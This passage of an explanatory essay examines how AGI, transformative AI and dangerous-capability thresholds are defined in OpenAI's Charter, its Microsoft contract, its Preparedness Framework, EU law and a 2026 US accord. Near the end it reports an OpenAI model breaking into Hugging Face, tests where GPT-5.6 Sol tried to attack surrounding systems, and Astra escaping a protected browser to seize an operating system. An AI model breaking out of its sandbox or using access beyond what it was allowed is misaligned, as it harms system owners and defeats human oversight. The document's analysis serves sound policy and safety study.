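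Carlsmith accepts that many tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, may not require a system that plans. But he expects strong incentives to build planners, because they are useful for many other tasks and may be the cheapest way to automate some of them. An investor, for example, might want a system that finds its own ways to make money with almost no supervision. Training could also produce the ability to plan without anyone intending it. A collection of simple services might also form a planner together, just as a company can pursue a strategy although no employee does all the work.

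Drexler's picture weakens the assumption that highly capable AI must be a single agent, and it suggests a safer way to use AI. But it gives much less protection against the loss of leverage, because an economy with a cheap service for every task might have little need for workers, even if none of the services had goals of its own.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that crossing an ability threshold would suddenly change the world. They call treating AGI as a milestone for transformative AI "seductive but misguided" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Their AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and whose use soon changed world politics. A system announced as AGI might meet one definition and fail another, and the company's customers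 would have no reason to behave differently the next day.

A general-purpose system could pass many tests and still fail at ordinary jobs. For example, it could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, but this wouldn't help it run a warehouse. Firms and governments would also have to adapt to it, and adapting to steam and electricity took decades. People move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so the tasks that make up "most economically valuable work" keep changing.

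Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. A system may be good at planning a company's finances, but it can't spend the company's money unless someone gives it access to the accounts. Its effects therefore depend on the permissions, checks and laws around it as well as on its abilities. They conclude that no level of ability would by itself make human control impossible, and that no one can tell on the day of a system's release whether it will transform society. They also don't expect the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly across borders.

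The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself recursively within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that present judgements about what AI can't do will no longer apply. For example, a human manager might need years to reorganise a factory, but a far more capable system might design a new one and direct robots to build it.

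The reply depends on disputed forecasts of self-improvement, and even a brilliant system would be slowed by physical processes, such as concrete setting. However, the evidence for slow adoption comes from technologies such as electricity, which couldn't do research. It is good evidence about how quickly hospitals and schools will adopt AI in the next few years, but weaker evidence about the adoption of machines that could solve many of the problems that slow it.

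Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that require many users. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, and one copy may be enough for a cyberattack. The distinction between ability and power is more convincing, but it supports a different worry. Even if people decide how much power machines have, competition could lead people to give them too much, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

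The disagreement matters most for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Better-defended computer networks would be useful whichever side is right. A rule that let only a few companies build powerful AI would be much riskier. It might give safety researchers more time if self-improvement were close, but otherwise it could concentrate wealth and influence without that benefit.

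## The thresholds in contracts, company policies and law

Contracts and laws have to specify when their terms take effect, so they are a practical test of both thresholds. OpenAI made two important commitments depend on AGI, and in 2026 it moved away from both commitments.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions. It planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

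This trigger is a forecast, so it can apply before AGI exists, which it must do to prevent a race. But forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so OpenAI could easily find some who thought the condition had not been met. The trigger also depends on a single project's chance of success. Suppose five equally good laboratories have a combined 90 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. Each has an 18 per cent chance of being first. If "success" means being first, none of them would have to step aside, even though AGI was very likely and the laboratories were evenly matched.

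OpenAI would also have to conclude that it was behind and that its rival had good values, and it would have commercial reasons to deny both. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* nevertheless cited the promise as one way the company had tried to give itself the right incentives. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made no such promise and said only that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman did not explicitly withdraw the promise, but OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 names his five principles, not the Charter's, as the guide to its work.

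### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

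The Charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. According to a 2024 news report that Willison quotes, the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This makes sense as a contract term because it protects the investors' returns. But it is a strange measure of ability, because a very popular but limited product might pass and a human-level machine that was too expensive to use would fail.

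In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) listed the rights and payments that depended on the panel, and OpenAI (2026) announced new terms the following April:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
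| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer end its payments just by declaring that it had reached AGI, but The Decoder reported that the companies had not disclosed who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft (2026) published the same terms.

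Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, so this is an inference, but a convincing one. The announced terms depend on dates and amounts of money, which accountants can check. Brockman's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore had no obvious effect on the agreement. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments would have depended on the panel's verdict.

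### OpenAI's Critical level

AI companies' safety policies mostly use thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, which a system could have long before it matched people at everything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas and sets two levels in each:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
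| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

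A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified sufficiently strong safeguards.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a level. Experts can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to direct it.

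GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go through this process and receive a Critical rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

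OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It had also paused some training for two weeks, though mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

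The Critical level led to costly action within weeks, which no announcement of AGI has done. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether Astra met it and decided which safeguards were enough. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework, while smaller-scale work on its models continued. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September does not make clear when it had specified adequate safeguards, so it is uncertain whether the company kept to its rule about halting development.

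The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more cautious than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but each company could still lower its safeguards part of the way toward those of the least careful one.

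The choice of level also matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online post, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. It objects that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. The complaint that the Critical level is extremely high now looks weaker, since a model reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published this version of the framework, but the point about human hackers still stands.

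### Weapons and the pace of AI research

Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons and CB-2 help with new ones, which roughly matches OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical. These abilities are harder to test than hacking, because a tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer but can't let it make a real pathogen. OpenAI instead tests a model's knowledge of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to its release, and may add laboratory studies or expert reviews. It then judges what someone could probably do with the model's help.

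Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI. Measuring the pace is difficult, and so is working out how much of the increase AI caused. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 15 points a year on some scale and now improve by 30. The company has also bought many more chips, which alone would have raised the pace to 22 points. AI has then made progress only about 1.4 times as fast (30/22), so the company has not reached the threshold. Nobody can observe the figure of 22, because it describes a year in which the company had the new chips but no help from AI.

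OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a larger speed-up. One sign would be an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of 20), with this pace continuing for several months. Three months at that pace would produce about three such improvements, so the company would confirm the acceleration only after its models had become far more capable. The framework also lists an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This might appear early enough to serve as a warning, but it raises the familiar questions of which research tasks count and which scientists the agent has to beat.

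### Computing power, revenue and "super intelligence"

Lawmakers have mostly chosen quantities that are easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

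A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For a standard language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) multiplied by the number of pieces of text used in training. With 10 trillion pieces of text, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold, and a model with 200 billion needs 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also includes limits on computing power, which would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it.

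However, the threshold is a poor guide to ability, and it gets worse over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power, about 1.1 × 10^24 calculations. The law's strictest duties would not apply to that model unless officials lowered the threshold or added the model themselves.

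Illinois's SB 315 uses the developer's revenue as a threshold, which is also easy to check and spares small firms the cost of compliance. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a well-funded start-up could build a dangerous one before it had sold anything.

OpenAI has since proposed a measure closer to ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman want shared safety standards to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Each time their models were about to pass a set limit, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better.

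Laboratories can calculate perplexity while they train a model, but their figures are hard to compare because they divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose one model gives every word a probability of 1/16. Another splits each word into two pieces and gives each piece a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts this problem and also accepts that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

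The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, has no comparable threshold. The signatories agreed to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text, but none of the quoted passages defines "super intelligence". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not specify a common testing method.

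On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the legal definition of AI in a 2020 act still stands, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition of the new term. Until the new term has its own definition, an agency could call an ordinary spam filter super intelligence, which is almost the opposite of what Bostrom meant.

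### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger is useful if people can observe it before the harm occurs, those who would lose from it can't easily dispute it, and everyone knows what must happen next.

| Trigger | Observable in advance? | Hard to dispute? | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival close to AGI (Charter) | Only as a forecast | No | Stop competing and assist |
| AGI, verified by a panel | Only once the system exists | No, without public criteria | End certain payments and rights |
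| A transition like the Industrial Revolution | No | No | None |
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Yes, through tests | Partly, but the company judges | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| Computing power used in training | Yes, before training | Yes | Notify officials, test the model and reduce risks |

Human-level AI could in principle be a usable trigger if everyone agreed on which tasks the AI must do, which people it is compared with, and at what price. The contract shows why agreement is difficult even for two companies with excellent lawyers, since any definition favors one of them over the other. Transformative AI is much less suitable as a trigger, because its effects may take decades to appear, too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model next week.

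Thresholds for computing power and for dangerous abilities work better together than separately. A computing power threshold can identify the models that need testing before anyone knows what they can do, and the test results can then determine which safeguards those models need. Using outside testers would make the results harder to dispute.

Even so, thresholds for ability don't measure how a system will behave. A different unreleased OpenAI model, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, broke into Hugging Face. In simulated tests based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. The tests show that a more capable model is not always more dangerous, though they are OpenAI's own and Astra might behave differently outside them.

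Narrow thresholds also miss harms that build up slowly. OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework, partly because it considered persuasion a problem for society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will gradually lose influence. This loss might be permanent, but no test of a single model could detect it. A threshold for it would have to measure changes in society. For example, governments could be required to act if labour's share of national income fell below a set level. Even that measure could be disputed, since Allen and Crafts still disagree about whether labour's share fell in Britain between 1800 and 1860.
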